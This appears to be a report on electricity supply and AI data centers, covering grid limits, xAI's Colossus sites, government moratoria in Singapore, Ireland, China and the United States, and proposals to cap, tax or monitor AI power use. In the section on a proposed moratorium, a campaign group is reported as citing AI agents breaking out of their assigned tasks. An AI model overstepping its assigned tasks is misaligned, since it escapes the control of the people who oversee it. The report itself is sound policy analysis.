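The main difficulty is reliability. Data centers typically aim to be available at least 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year. To draw less from the grid, an operator would have to pause training, send users' requests to another site, or switch to batteries and generators. Ostrovsky says data centers would already be doing this if it were easy. ERCOT offers power plants a similar arrangement, in which they can connect early if they agree to reduce their output when the lines are full.

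### From Colossus 1 to Colossus 2

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, showed how quickly a developer can build a data center without waiting for a full grid connection. When its first Colossus site opened in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024, the site could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid. According to Works in Progress, xAI installed 422 MW of gas turbines and planned to keep them as backup once the grid connection was ready. Ostrovsky reports that the company brought 140 MW of data center capacity online in 122 days.

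The turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls, and University of Tennessee researchers found that levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can worsen respiratory disease, spiked in neighborhoods near the site.

xAI's second site, Colossus 2, is also in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists it as the world's largest AI data center in November 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimated in September that its computers could draw 946 MW, almost seven times the 140 MW that xAI first brought online in Memphis. That increase took about two years and fits a wider trend, in which the record for the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

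Colossus is good evidence that a rich company can get about a gigawatt of power for one project. It is weaker evidence of what the whole industry can do, because few companies can now get turbines as quickly as xAI did in 2024.

### Whether power or chips are scarcer

The heads of the largest AI companies say that the supply of electricity limits them. Works in Progress quotes Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, as saying that "every data center in the future will be power-limited." Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would build larger training clusters if it could get the energy. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a "severe near-term supply crunch" in electricity. Executives have an interest in warning of a shortage, because the warnings may persuade governments to speed up permits.

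Prices are better evidence of a shortage. PJM, the largest US grid operator, serves an area stretching from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina. In its 2025 auction, electricity suppliers there paid $14.7 billion to ensure that enough generating capacity would be available, up from $2.2 billion a year earlier. PJM still could not buy as much capacity as it expected to need, although speculative requests like those that distort the Texas forecasts may have inflated that expectation.

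Epoch AI now takes the opposite view. Its 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* concluded that power would probably be the first limit on growth, followed by chip manufacturing. But by December 2025, Epoch AI was arguing that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought.

Its main argument is that electricity costs little compared with hardware, so companies that can afford the chips can also afford expensive power. In the earlier example, raising the price of electricity from $0.08 to $0.20 per kWh, about what on-site gas power can cost, adds only 11% to the cost of running the data center. The operator is better off paying about $1,050 more per kilowatt for a year of electricity than leaving the machines idle for that year, which would lose $9,000 per kilowatt.

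This argument is about the price of power, but the main problem is the wait for new power. Paying more cannot get a new transmission line built right away, but it can buy an earlier place in the queue for turbines. AI companies have room to outbid other buyers, since only about 10% of the turbines ordered in the United States in 2025 were tracked as going directly to data centers. Utilities and factories would then wait longer or pay more. Developers can also spread one training run over several sites linked by fiber-optic cable, so they do not need all the power in one place.

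The reported price of a grid connection suggests that companies cannot yet easily get around the shortage by generating their own power. *Texas Greenlights 2GW Data Center Without Naming the Grid's Cost* (Raman, 2026) reports that operators value connections at close to $25 million per megawatt, or $25,000 per kilowatt, and quotes IREN, a data center developer, calling them "the scarcest input in this entire industry." In the earlier example, on-site gas power would cost only about $5,300 per kilowatt more than grid power over five years. A company that could get gas turbines quickly would not pay $25,000 to avoid that extra cost, so either few companies can get them quickly or the reported price is too high. The price may quite possibly be too high, since IREN benefits when investors think connections are valuable.

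Memory chips are in short supply as well as power. If power were the only shortage, unsold chips would pile up and their parts would get cheaper. Instead, the price of memory soared, and stocks fell from almost four months' supply in late 2024 to around three weeks' a year later. Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that memory makers can supply enough memory for at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year worldwide through 2027. A new chip factory takes about two years to open. In 2025, the capacity to package finished chips was also a limit.

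AI chip sales are still growing quickly. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. This suggests that buyers expect to have enough power to run most of the chips they buy.

Capital has been less of a constraint so far, and spending is still rising. But AI companies will depend more on lenders from now on. The IEA expects the largest companies to invest almost all the cash from their operations in 2026, and AI companies issued around $200 billion of debt in 2025.

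Local opposition could be harder to overcome with money, because a company that can afford its own gas plant still needs permission to build it. Opposition blocked or delayed 20 US projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025. *The hard physics and complex economics of AI's insatiable hunger for power* (Gillin, 2026) cites a survey in which three quarters of Americans opposed new data centers in their communities.

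Chips probably limit how much AI computing the world can add through 2027, while power has more influence on where it goes and when each site opens. Memory supply could recover by 2028 as new factories start running, but a turbine ordered in late 2026 might not arrive until 2031. Power would then be the tighter limit in the United States, unless demand for AI slowed or more sites accepted power interruptions at peak times.

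### Efficiency at a site without spare power

If a site already uses all the power it can get and has customers waiting, it will use an efficiency gain to do more computing rather than to lower its electricity bill. This is the 100% rebound described in the earlier example.

When power is scarce, better cooling may not reduce a site's electricity use, even though its rebound is usually small. Suppose a site has a 100 MW connection and lowers its PUE from 1.4 to 1.1. Its computers can then draw 91 MW instead of 71 MW and do 27% more work. If the operator uses the extra power for new machines, the site uses as much electricity as before.

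A shortage of power also changes which chips are worth buying. Suppose a new chip does 40% more computing per watt than an old one, roughly a year's progress according to Epoch AI. An operator with plenty of power would save about $200 a year on electricity for work that used to need one kilowatt, so it would pay only about 2% more for machines to do that work.

Now suppose that the operator has no spare power and earns $5,000 a year per kilowatt above its costs, about what it would need to recover the cost of a $25,000 connection over five years. Each kilowatt brings in $14,700 a year with the old chips and $20,580 with the new ones, if the price of computing stays the same. The operator could pay about 18% more for the same computing capacity with the new chips and still make as much profit per kilowatt as with the old ones. If Huang is right that every data center will be short of power,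 performance per watt will be worth much more to buyers than the electricity it saves. Nvidia, which sells new chips, would benefit.

Data centers can also use more energy under a fixed power limit, because few sites draw all the power they are allowed throughout the year. The IEA cites a study in which very large data centers used an average of 75% of their connected capacity, and smaller shared sites 57%. Operators keep part of the unused capacity in reserve for equipment failures and future growth. But if an operator used batteries and better scheduling to raise its average from 75% to 90%, it would use 20% more electricity without a larger connection.

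## Governments that limited power for computing: Singapore, Ireland and China

American data centers wait for power mainly because utilities and manufacturers cannot build equipment fast enough, but some governments have deliberately limited the power available to data centers. These limits restrain electricity use where they apply, but companies can build elsewhere, so the effect on world electricity use depends on how much of the blocked demand moves.

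### Singapore's pause and the growth of Johor

In 2019 Singapore's government told companies to stop adding data center capacity. Its Economic Development Board said that data centers use a lot of land, water and energy, and that their growth had to fit Singapore's climate commitments. Singapore has little land and burns imported gas for nearly all its electricity, and data centers used about 7% of that electricity in 2020.

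The government later allowed a few new sites, chosen through competitions. Global Compliance News' *Singapore pilot call for application to build green data centres* (2022) lists the conditions proposed for the first competition: between 10 and 30 MW per site, a PUE of 1.3 or lower, and at most three winners. The competition opened in July 2022, according to IMDA's *Launch of pilot Data Centre Call for Application* (2022), and the government awarded 80 MW in 2023. A second competition, announced in December 2025, offers at least 200 MW. Morgan Lewis' *Singapore Announces Data Center Capacity Allocation Call* (2026) says applicants must demonstrate "world-class efficiency and sustainability." Mingtiandi's *Singapore launches application process for 200MW of new data centres* adds that companies may get more capacity if they use green energy, and that the government also considers what each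 project would do for the economy.

Singapore's two competitions add up to about 280 MW, less than a third of the power of xAI's Colossus 2 site in Tennessee. Because this capacity is fixed, requiring a PUE of 1.3 instead of 1.6 gives Singapore 23% more computing rather than reducing its electricity use.

Much of the data center construction that Singapore turned away went to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait. Johor has cheaper land and electricity, and it is close enough to serve Singapore's customers with almost no added delay. The market research firm DC Byte put Johor's data center capacity at about 10 MW in 2021 and over 1.3 GW in 2024, although the later figure includes sites still under construction or only planned.

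The pause cannot explain all of that growth. Suppose, for illustration, that Singapore would otherwise have added 100 MW a year, or 500 MW over five years. Subtracting the 80 MW it did award leaves 420 MW, about a third of Johor's total. The rest would have come from the AI boom and from Johor's lower costs, which would have attracted some companies even without a pause. The shift to Johor may also have raised emissions, since Malaysia burns a lot of coal for electricity and Singapore burns almost none. By late 2024 Johor was itself rejecting some applications because of concerns about water and power.

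### Ireland's restrictions around Dublin

Ireland attracted data centers earlier than most of Europe, and most are near Dublin. The Central Statistics Office estimates that they used 5% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2015 and 22% in 2024. Mondaq's *CRU sets out revised grid connection pathway for data centres* reports that Ireland's total demand had grown by 24% since 2015. On these figures, data centers account for more than four fifths of the increase.

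In November 2021 Ireland's Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU) told the grid operators to offer a data center a connection only if it was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. The operators had to consider whether the site was in an area short of power, whether it could bring its own generation or storage, and whether it could cut its use when asked. William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections* concludes that these criteria were so strict that they amounted to a moratorium, though the CRU said it was not imposing one. EirGrid, one of the operators, did not expect to connect more sites around Dublin before 2028.

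Electricity use by Irish data centers still rose from about 4 TWh in 2021 to 7 TWh in 2024, because the rule applied only to new connections. Many companies had existing contracts for more power than they were using and could fill their sites over several years. Growth slowed from 31% in 2022 to 10% in 2024. A limit on new connections should eventually have this effect, but the slowdown could also mean that the companies had already installed most of the machines they wanted.

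The effect of Ireland's limits on other countries is harder to trace than Johor's boom. Cloud companies can serve many European customers from Frankfurt, London or Madrid as easily as from Dublin, and all of those markets were already growing. Some developers stayed in Ireland and asked for gas connections to generate their own electricity, which avoids the grid shortage but does not lower energy use.

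The CRU replaced the 2021 rule in December 2025. Matheson's *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* (2026) describes the new policy as an attempt to balance security of supply, limits of the grid and national carbon targets. It applies only to data centers, according to Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025). DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) lists the main tests for sites with a connection above 10 megavolt-amperes, which is roughly 10 MW:

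- The site has to provide new generation, on site or nearby, that can run on demand.
- New renewable projects have to produce at least 80% as much electricity as the site uses in a year.
- The grid operators also consider where the site would connect.

The Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025) reports that batteries can count toward the first test, and that the power plants or batteries must match the site's own demand.

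These conditions are hard to meet. A site that draws 100 MW all year uses 876 GWh, and 80% of that is about 700 GWh. Producing that much would take about 270 MW of wind turbines averaging 30% of their maximum output. The site also needs 100 MW of power plants or batteries for when the wind is weak. However, the policy does not cap data centers' total electricity use. A company can build if it can pay for the generation, so Ireland has moved from rationing connections to making new sites more expensive.

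### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run machines that repeatedly guess the answer to a mathematical puzzle, and the first to find one receives new bitcoins. The combined speed of all the machines is called the hashrate and is measured in exahashes per second (EH/s), where one exahash is a billion billion guesses. China had over 75% of the world's hashrate in September 2019 and still had about 46% in April 2021.

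The Chinese government announced a crackdown on Bitcoin mining in May 2021 because it was worried about financial risk and because mining conflicted with its targets for energy use and carbon emissions. Provinces ordered miners to shut down within weeks. Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, found that the world's hashrate fell by 38% in June, with its lowest point, 57 EH/s, on June 27.

| Share of world hashrate | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
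|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% |
| China | about 46% | 0% | 21.1% |

Miners moved quickly because their machines are small and need little besides cheap electricity. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports that the hashrate had almost recovered by December 21, at 194 EH/s, and reached a record of 248 EH/s in February 2022. The loss lasted about six months. Hashrate is only a rough guide to electricity use, because the newer machines miners bought in those months made more guesses per unit of energy.

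The ban was also less complete than it first appeared. China's reported share of the world's hashrate rose from zero in August to 22% in September, too fast for miners to have built new sites. The Cambridge researchers think many miners had continued in secret and hidden their locations behind foreign internet connections. But most Chinese machines must have stopped at first, because the world's hashrate fell, and hiding a machine's location does not affect that total.

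Some of the countries the miners moved to were badly prepared. Kazakhstan had repeated power outages in late 2021, and its government then raised taxes on miners and began shutting down unregistered ones. The Cambridge researchers also cite work by Alex de Vries and colleagues suggesting that the ban made Bitcoin's environmental footprint worse. Miners in China had used a lot of hydropower in the rainy season, and many of them moved to places that burn coal or gas.

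### Why more efficient miners don't save much electricity

Bitcoin's software fixes the number of coins miners can earn. If miners make guesses faster, the software makes the puzzle harder, so someone still finds an answer about every ten minutes. A miner with a better machine gets a larger share of the reward, but miners as a group do not get more coins.

New miners keep joining as long as they can make a profit, so total spending on mining tends toward the value of the reward. If R is the reward's value in a year, s is electricity's share of mining costs, and p is the price of electricity, then:

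electricity used ≈ s × R ÷ p

This formula does not include the machines' efficiency, although efficiency can change s. If the reward is worth $10 billion a year, electricity is 80% of costs, and a kilowatt-hour costs $0.05, miners use 160 TWh a year. If new machines then halve both the electricity and the equipment cost per guess, miners make twice as many guesses and still use 160 TWh, a rebound of 100%. If the value of the reward doubles, they use 320 TWh.

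If an efficiency gain halves only the electricity used per guess, the cost of a guess falls by 40%. Miners then make 67% more guesses, because mining behaves like a market with a price elasticity of exactly 1. Electricity use falls by 17% rather than the expected 50%, a rebound of 67%.

The same reasoning explains the quick recovery after China's ban. The ban did not change the number of coins on offer, so with 38% of the hashrate gone, each remaining machine earned about 61% more once the software had adjusted the puzzle's difficulty. That made it worthwhile to switch on old machines and to ship Chinese ones abroad. A ban in one country could reduce mining permanently only if miners could not find similarly cheap power elsewhere.

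### How far AI resembles Bitcoin

The race to build the best AI model is the closest parallel to cryptocurrency mining. Like miners, AI developers use efficiency gains to compete. With fixed training budgets, the rebound is again 100%, meaning that extra computing uses all the energy saved.

AI differs from bitcoin mining mainly in that its total revenue is not fixed. A faster mining machine cannot create more bitcoins, but better or cheaper AI can bring in new customers. Extra computation may also give an AI customer a better answer, whereas a miner's extra guesses benefit only that miner. Total spending on AI can therefore rise when costs fall, and the rebound can exceed 100%. The rebound can also stay well below 100% where customers already have all the AI they want for a task.

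Electricity also matters much less to an AI company, making up about 7% of costs in the earlier example of an AI data center. With an elasticity of 1, halving only the electricity used per token would cause a rebound of about 4%, compared with 67% for the miners above. For the same reason, AI companies do not need to search the world for the cheapest power, and they care more about how soon they can get it.

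AI data centers would also be slower than miners to leave a country that banned them. A miner can put machines in a shipping container, while a large AI site needs a building, cooling and a powerful grid connection. But a company that has not started building can more easily choose another location, so limits on new data centers are likely to cause more relocation than the difficulty of moving existing ones suggests.

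### Limits in Alberta and the United States

In June 2025 the grid operator in the Canadian province of Alberta capped new connections for large customers at a total of 1.2 GW until 2028. Developers had asked for more than 16 GW, which exceeded the province's record peak demand of about 12 GW. The operator wanted to keep the grid reliable while it worked out longer-term rules. One project near Edmonton received 907 MW, about three quarters of the allowance. At the same time, Alberta's government was trying to attract data centers and encouraged developers to supply their own power.

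New York was the first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center pause. Its legislature passed a one-year moratorium on June 4, 2026, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. Governor Kathy Hochul then issued her own executive order on July 14. It pauses environmental permits for projects of 50 MW or more for up to a year, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026). King (2026), in *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY*, reports that she wants to use the pause to write rules that protect the environment and electricity customers. ECOS's *New York governor issues first statewide moratorium on large scale data centers* adds that a state agency must study data centers' environmental effects.

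Texas nominally went further. *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (ABC13 Houston, 2026) puts the combined demand of the projects in the state's audit at 200 GW. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) reports that Governor Abbott had already paused new grid connections when he told the state's environmental regulator on September 21 to stop issuing permits to data centers. Abbott wrote that data centers "must pay their own way." He was running for reelection, and the projects had angered many communities.

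Two campaign groups counted 35 permitting actions in Texas in the weeks after Abbott ordered a moratorium, according to *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026).

Local limits have spread much faster than state ones. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data center construction. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, voted in September to pause new applications, according to a headline published with DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centers by November 4, 46 of them in favor of tighter controls.

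| Place | Limit | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alberta | 1.2 GW for new large connections | Due to run until 2028 |
| New York | No environmental permits for sites of 50 MW or more | In force for up to a year from July |
| Texas | Pause on grid connections, later also on permits | Permit reviews resumed; audit due by December |
| Boise, Idaho | Moratorium on "mega data centers" | In force since November 10 |
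| Edmond, Oklahoma | No rezoning or building applications | Extended to June 30, 2027 |
| Memphis, Tennessee | 135-day pause | Passed on October 20; council still discussing permanent rules |
| US Congress | Bills for a national pause | Not passed by mid-November |

Some of these pauses are mostly precautionary. Boise had no applications for the kind of site it banned. Memphis, where xAI built its first Colossus site, chose a four-and-a-half-month pause after its council split 6–6 on an 18-month one.

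A national data center moratorium has supporters in both parties. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) describes a bill by the Democratic representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and reports that the Republican senator Josh Hawley urged his party to act before it lost its Senate majority. Hawley had earlier cosponsored a narrower bill that would make data centers supply their own power. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium on buildup* (2026) reports that leading House Democrats also called for a national moratorium in mid-November. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

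### Moving demand and reducing it

The research firm SemiAnalysis has made the best estimate of what the local American limits have achieved, by checking them project by project. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that about 21 GW of planned capacity is in places with a moratorium, but that the firm expects delays at only three projects, with a combined 2.3 GW. The other projects are outside the exact area covered, already have the permit in question, or will not need it until the moratorium ends.

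SemiAnalysis compares the 2.3 GW with the 38 GW it expects to come online in 2027, a forecast that looks high given the worldwide shortage of memory chips. The 2.3 GW figure leaves out the Texas permit pause and cannot include projects that developers never proposed because they expected opposition. The total effect is probably larger, though still small next to the industry's plans.

Even a real delay may not reduce electricity use. At an average of 75% of capacity, the three delayed projects would have used about 15 TWh a year, or 3% of Berkeley Lab's central forecast for American data centers in 2028. The delay would save that electricity only if the chips meant for those sites went unused. As long as chips are scarcer than power, their owners are more likely to install them elsewhere, in which case the limit changes only where the electricity is used.

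Limits reduce total use when they make computing more expensive everywhere or when companies run out of other places to build. Based on the previous section's figures for on-site gas, a site that has to generate its own electricity might cost about 11% more to run. If every AI data center faced that increase and passed it on to customers, use would fall by 7–19% in the long run, assuming an elasticity between 0.7 and 2. A rule in one country has far less effect, because customers can buy from sites that did not pay for their own power plants. The Irish policy should therefore protect the Irish grid without changing world demand much.

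Most of these governments count it as a success when demand moves elsewhere. Boise's leaders want to protect the city's own water and electricity, and Singapore had a land shortage that Johor did not share. But the place that receives the demand may be less able to handle it, as Kazakhstan found. Turner Lee and West make a related objection to the American pauses in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, arguing that governments still need to hold data center companies accountable. A pause does give a city time to write rules for that, and Memphis and Marshalltown, Iowa, have been using theirs to do so.

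None of the limits that governments adopted was meant to slow AI progress. Singapore, Ireland and China acted before ChatGPT existed, and the later limits in Alberta and the United States mostly concern electricity supply, bills, water and noise. The proposed national pause is a partial exception, since Progressive Secretary's *Tell Congress to pass the "Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act"* presents it as a way to ensure safety. New York's 50 MW threshold applies equally to sites that train AI models and sites that store bank records, and a developer that cannot build there can train the same model in another state.

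## Proposals to slow or control advanced AI through electricity

Some lawmakers and researchers want to use electricity to control AI. A government could limit the power that data centers get to slow AI development, or tax that power to make it more expensive. It could also use power draw to find large AI sites and check what their owners do there.

### A pause on new AI data centers

The best-known proposal to slow AI is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Bernie Sanders introduced in the US Senate in March 2026. Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, presented it as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity." PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), published before the November elections, called the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber.

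The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers. It covers any site where a company develops or runs AI models at scale, and any site above 20 MW that has liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kW to a single rack. The pause would end only when Congress passed laws meeting a long list of conditions. Those laws would have to require federal officials to review AI products before release and let communities reject a data center. Other conditions concern electricity bills, subsidies and union jobs.

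Existing data centers could keep running, which would weaken any slowdown. Epoch AI tracks 96 AI data centers, mostly in the United States, whose computers can draw a combined 15.1 GW. Colossus 2 alone can supply 946 MW to its computers, more than the 810 MW estimated earlier for a training run about four times as large as GPT-4.5's. Developers could therefore probably train at least one more generation of larger models without a new building.

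In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, the policy advocate Nat Purser objects that the bill tries to slow AI by limiting computing, and to limit computing by regulating buildings. She doubts that such an indirect approach would work. She adds that the 20 MW threshold would also cover ordinary cloud data centers, and that AI made up only about a quarter of data center workloads in 2025. However, a narrower rule would be easier to evade, because the same building can hold either AI servers or ordinary cloud servers.

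Purser thinks the bill mixes too many goals, but some campaigners want to combine them. Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026) promotes a "Limits to AI Act" from CASSE, a group that campaigns against endless economic growth. It argues for limits because AI agents have broken out of their assigned tasks and because AI uses energy and water.

### How quickly a power cap would loosen

A government could instead cap the total power that AI developers use. The following calculation, which is this report's own, assumes that a developer's total power and the share used for training stay fixed. It also assumes that performance per watt improves 1.35-fold a year as the developer replaces its chips, and that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability sixfold a year, which is Ho and colleagues' uncertain estimate.

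Effective computing is the amount of computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Each year, the same power would provide more of it by a factor of:

1.35 × 6 ≈ 8.1

To hold effective computing constant, the government would have to cut the power allowance by 1 − 1/8.1, or about 88%, every year. A developer that started with 1 GW would have 123 MW after one year, 15 MW after two and less than 2 MW after three. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a faster rate of improvement in performance per watt, 1.6-fold a year, which would raise the annual cut to 90%. Cuts this large would soon shut down most AI services, so any cap a government could sustain would probably let effective computing grow.

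Algorithms might improve more slowly under a cap, because researchers test new ideas by running experiments, which also need computing. The last column of the table shows how much this matters, using Ho and colleagues' equation, in which the best models have recently improved by about 0.55 units a year. With fixed power, better chips would contribute 0.168 × ln(1.35), or 0.05 units, and better algorithms would contribute 0.30 units at their current pace.

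| Yearly gain from algorithms | Growth in effective computing at fixed power | Yearly power cut that would prevent growth | Model improvement at fixed power, compared with the recent pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-fold, as now | 8.1-fold | 88% | 63% |
| 2.4-fold | 3.3-fold | 70% | 36% |
| None | 1.35-fold | 26% | 9% |

If algorithms kept improving at the current rate, a fixed cap on electricity would slow the improvement of the best models by a little over a third. The cap could slow it much more if algorithmic progress depends heavily on growth in computing, but nobody has measured that dependence well. Progress is unlikely to stop completely, because better chips would still allow 35% more experiments each year on the same power.

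### Which uses would lose power first

A developer under a power cap would probably first cut the uses that earned or mattered least, such as free video generation, and protect the training runs that keep it competitive. Training's share of its power would then likely rise.

Suppose training takes 10% of a developer's power when the cap begins. To keep up the recent pace of improvement, training computation has to grow about 4.5-fold a year. Better chips provide a 1.35-fold increase, so the power for training has to grow about 3.3-fold a year. The developer could manage this for almost two years by taking power from its other work, but by then it would have hardly any left to serve customers. It would lose revenue well before that, so the cap would eventually affect training by shrinking the company's budget.

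A government could decide which uses of AI get power. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, expects that AI will outgrow the available power and that governments will have to choose between uses such as healthcare and defense (Stan, 2026, *Bank of England governor warns AI may need to be rationed*). But to ration power this way, officials would need to know what the chips in each building were doing. If they knew that, they could limit large training runs directly and leave hospitals' AI systems alone.

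### Taxes on electricity and tokens

Shafik Hebous and Nate Vernon-Lin proposed in 2024 that governments tax data centers' electricity at 5.2 cents per kWh to reduce carbon emissions and air pollution. In the earlier example of an AI data center, the tax would add about $460, or 4.7%, to the $9,700 annual cost of each kilowatt. If operators passed on the whole cost and the long-run price elasticity of demand is between 0.7 and 2, AI use would fall by 3–9%. At their 2025 growth rate, AI-focused data centers would make up that loss in one to three months.

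The tax would also make efficient chips more attractive, because it would raise the example's electricity price of 8 cents by 65%. But electricity would still be only about 11% of the total cost.

Bornstein and Bedi (2026) object in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that a flat electricity tax penalizes sites with clean power and gives companies a reason to move. A carbon tax would solve the first problem, since a company with clean power would pay little or nothing, but for the same reason it would do little to slow AI.

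Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose that governments tax tokens where the customer is, whatever country the model runs in, which would make the tax harder to escape by moving a data center. Their main aims are to replace revenue that governments would lose if AI displaced workers, and to share AI's gains with countries that have no AI companies. At a rate of 10%, a provider would pay 10 cents for every dollar it billed. The tax would apply only to sales to final consumers, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt.

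If companies passed on a 10% tax in full, taxed use would fall by 6–17% in the long run, assuming the same elasticities. The tax would not directly affect training, because training involves no sale.

A token tax could be difficult to collect. Irwin and colleagues want cloud providers to check the token counts that AI companies report. If that failed, the tax office would charge a standard amount based on average use of that kind of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model's workings. The first two methods are unsolved research problems, so for now tax offices would need the third. A company that runs an open model on its own machines has no cloud provider to check its count, so Irwin and colleagues suggest monitoring GPUs.

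Irwin and colleagues compare their proposed token tax with a tax on floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic calculations that chips perform. If a developer halves the operations needed for 1,000 tokens, it would pay half as much under a FLOP tax but, they say, the same amount under a token tax. That makes a token tax a steadier source of revenue but a weaker incentive to save energy. The revenue may be less steady than they suggest, because their tax is a percentage of the price, so the tax per token would fall if the developer passed on its savings.

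Irwin and colleagues also consider the Jevons paradox, but they treat extra use as a benefit that a tax might prevent. They therefore propose collecting the tax only once AI has begun to transform the economy. The delay would be a drawback for a government that wanted to limit energy use.

### Allowances that grow with output

Bornstein and Bedi prefer tradable allowances. Each large AI company would receive a free yearly allowance of power for running its models, and efficient companies could sell what they did not need. Free allowances would give companies less reason to move abroad. The system would not cover training because Bornstein and Bedi fear that limiting it would harm research.

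They prove that companies would do less computing under this system. In their model, a company chooses the amount that gives the best balance between results and cost:

computing = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1 ÷ (k + 1))

k describes how results improve with extra computing, a is the cost of one operation, and b is the market price of the allowance for it, which is zero without the system. If k, a and b all equal 1, the company does 29% less computing than it would without the system.

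The proof treats each company's allowance as fixed, but the proposal's allocation rule gives a larger allowance to a company that computes more. The rule multiplies a company's number of operations by a benchmark for the power each operation should need, so it rewards efficiency but does not cap total power. If the adjustment is immediate, a company exactly at the benchmark gets a free allowance for each extra operation and has no reason to cut back. A company that needs 20% less power than the benchmark can sell its spare allowances, and in the same example it would do 15% more computing than without the system. Basing allowances on past output, as the European Union does for carbon, would delay this effect.

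### Why economists favor caps and taxes over standards

An efficiency standard requires companies to use less energy per task, but it causes a rebound if it also makes the task cheaper. A tax can cancel the fall in price, while a binding cap limits total energy use regardless of demand. In *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, Wiesner and colleagues cite the ecological economist Blake Alcott for the view that caps and Pigouvian taxes effectively limit rebound. A Pigouvian tax makes buyers pay for the harm an activity does to others.

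The next table, also calculated for this report, applies the policies to the earlier case in which every cost of a token halves and the price elasticity is 1.5.

| Policy | Price per token | Tokens used | Total electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency standard alone | −50% | +183% | +41% |
| Standard plus a tax that restores the old price | no change | no change | −50% |
| Standard plus a cap at the old electricity use | −37% | +100% | no change |
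| Standard plus a cap 20% lower | −27% | +60% | −20% |

The tax would have to be very high. In the example data center, costs total about $1.11 per kWh of electricity. After the efficiency gain, a token needs half as much electricity, so restoring its old price would require a tax of $1.11 per kWh, over 20 times what Hebous and Vernon-Lin proposed. The tax would also have to keep rising as AI got cheaper.

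A government can set a cap on electricity use without knowing the elasticity. If it uses a tax instead and misjudges the elasticity, it will miss its target. With a cap, it will meet the target, but electricity for AI may become more expensive than expected.

Both policies also let each company find its cheapest way to save energy, whereas a standard may require a particular method. Bornstein and Bedi cite a 2003 review in which Robert Stavins found that market-based policies had reduced pollution at low cost.

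Efficiency standards are still reasonable for cooling and other building overhead, where the rebound is small unless the site is short of power. A cap on electricity use matters more when the efficiency gains come from better chips and software.

A cap on energy use does not prevent computing from growing as efficiency improves. If effective computing grew eightfold in a year on a fixed amount of electricity, the result might satisfy a government that wanted to limit emissions, but it would not satisfy one that wanted to slow advanced AI.

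### Finding large sites from their power and cooling

Countries that agreed to limit AI would need to check that others were complying. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, includes energy monitoring among 12 ways to do this. Inspectors would look for data centers that used more energy than their reported work should need.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data center can be before inspectors miss it. Satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 MW by their cooling equipment. That is enough power for around 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Such a site can fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, and cooling towers are rare on buildings that small. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 43% of larger buildings.

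A 1 MW data center can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and a 0.1 MW data center fits in a shipping container. A computer program that searches satellite images found every site above 10 MW in its test but missed all four smaller ones. The sample was tiny, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW limit rests on a single study. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

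Electricity records have similar limits. A data center draws nearly constant power day and night, unlike most offices and shops. This pattern stands out at 10 MW, though Bitcoin mines and some factories show it too. A 0.1 MW data center is harder to pick out because it is one of millions of medium-sized commercial customers.

The 10 MW limit matters because some proposed treaties would ban fairly small training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten list proposals that would ban runs above thresholds from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A three-month run that used as much energy per operation as DeepSeek-V3 would draw about 0.5 MW at the lowest threshold and 540 MW at the highest. Satellites could help enforce the highest threshold but would probably miss a site only large enough to exceed the lowest.

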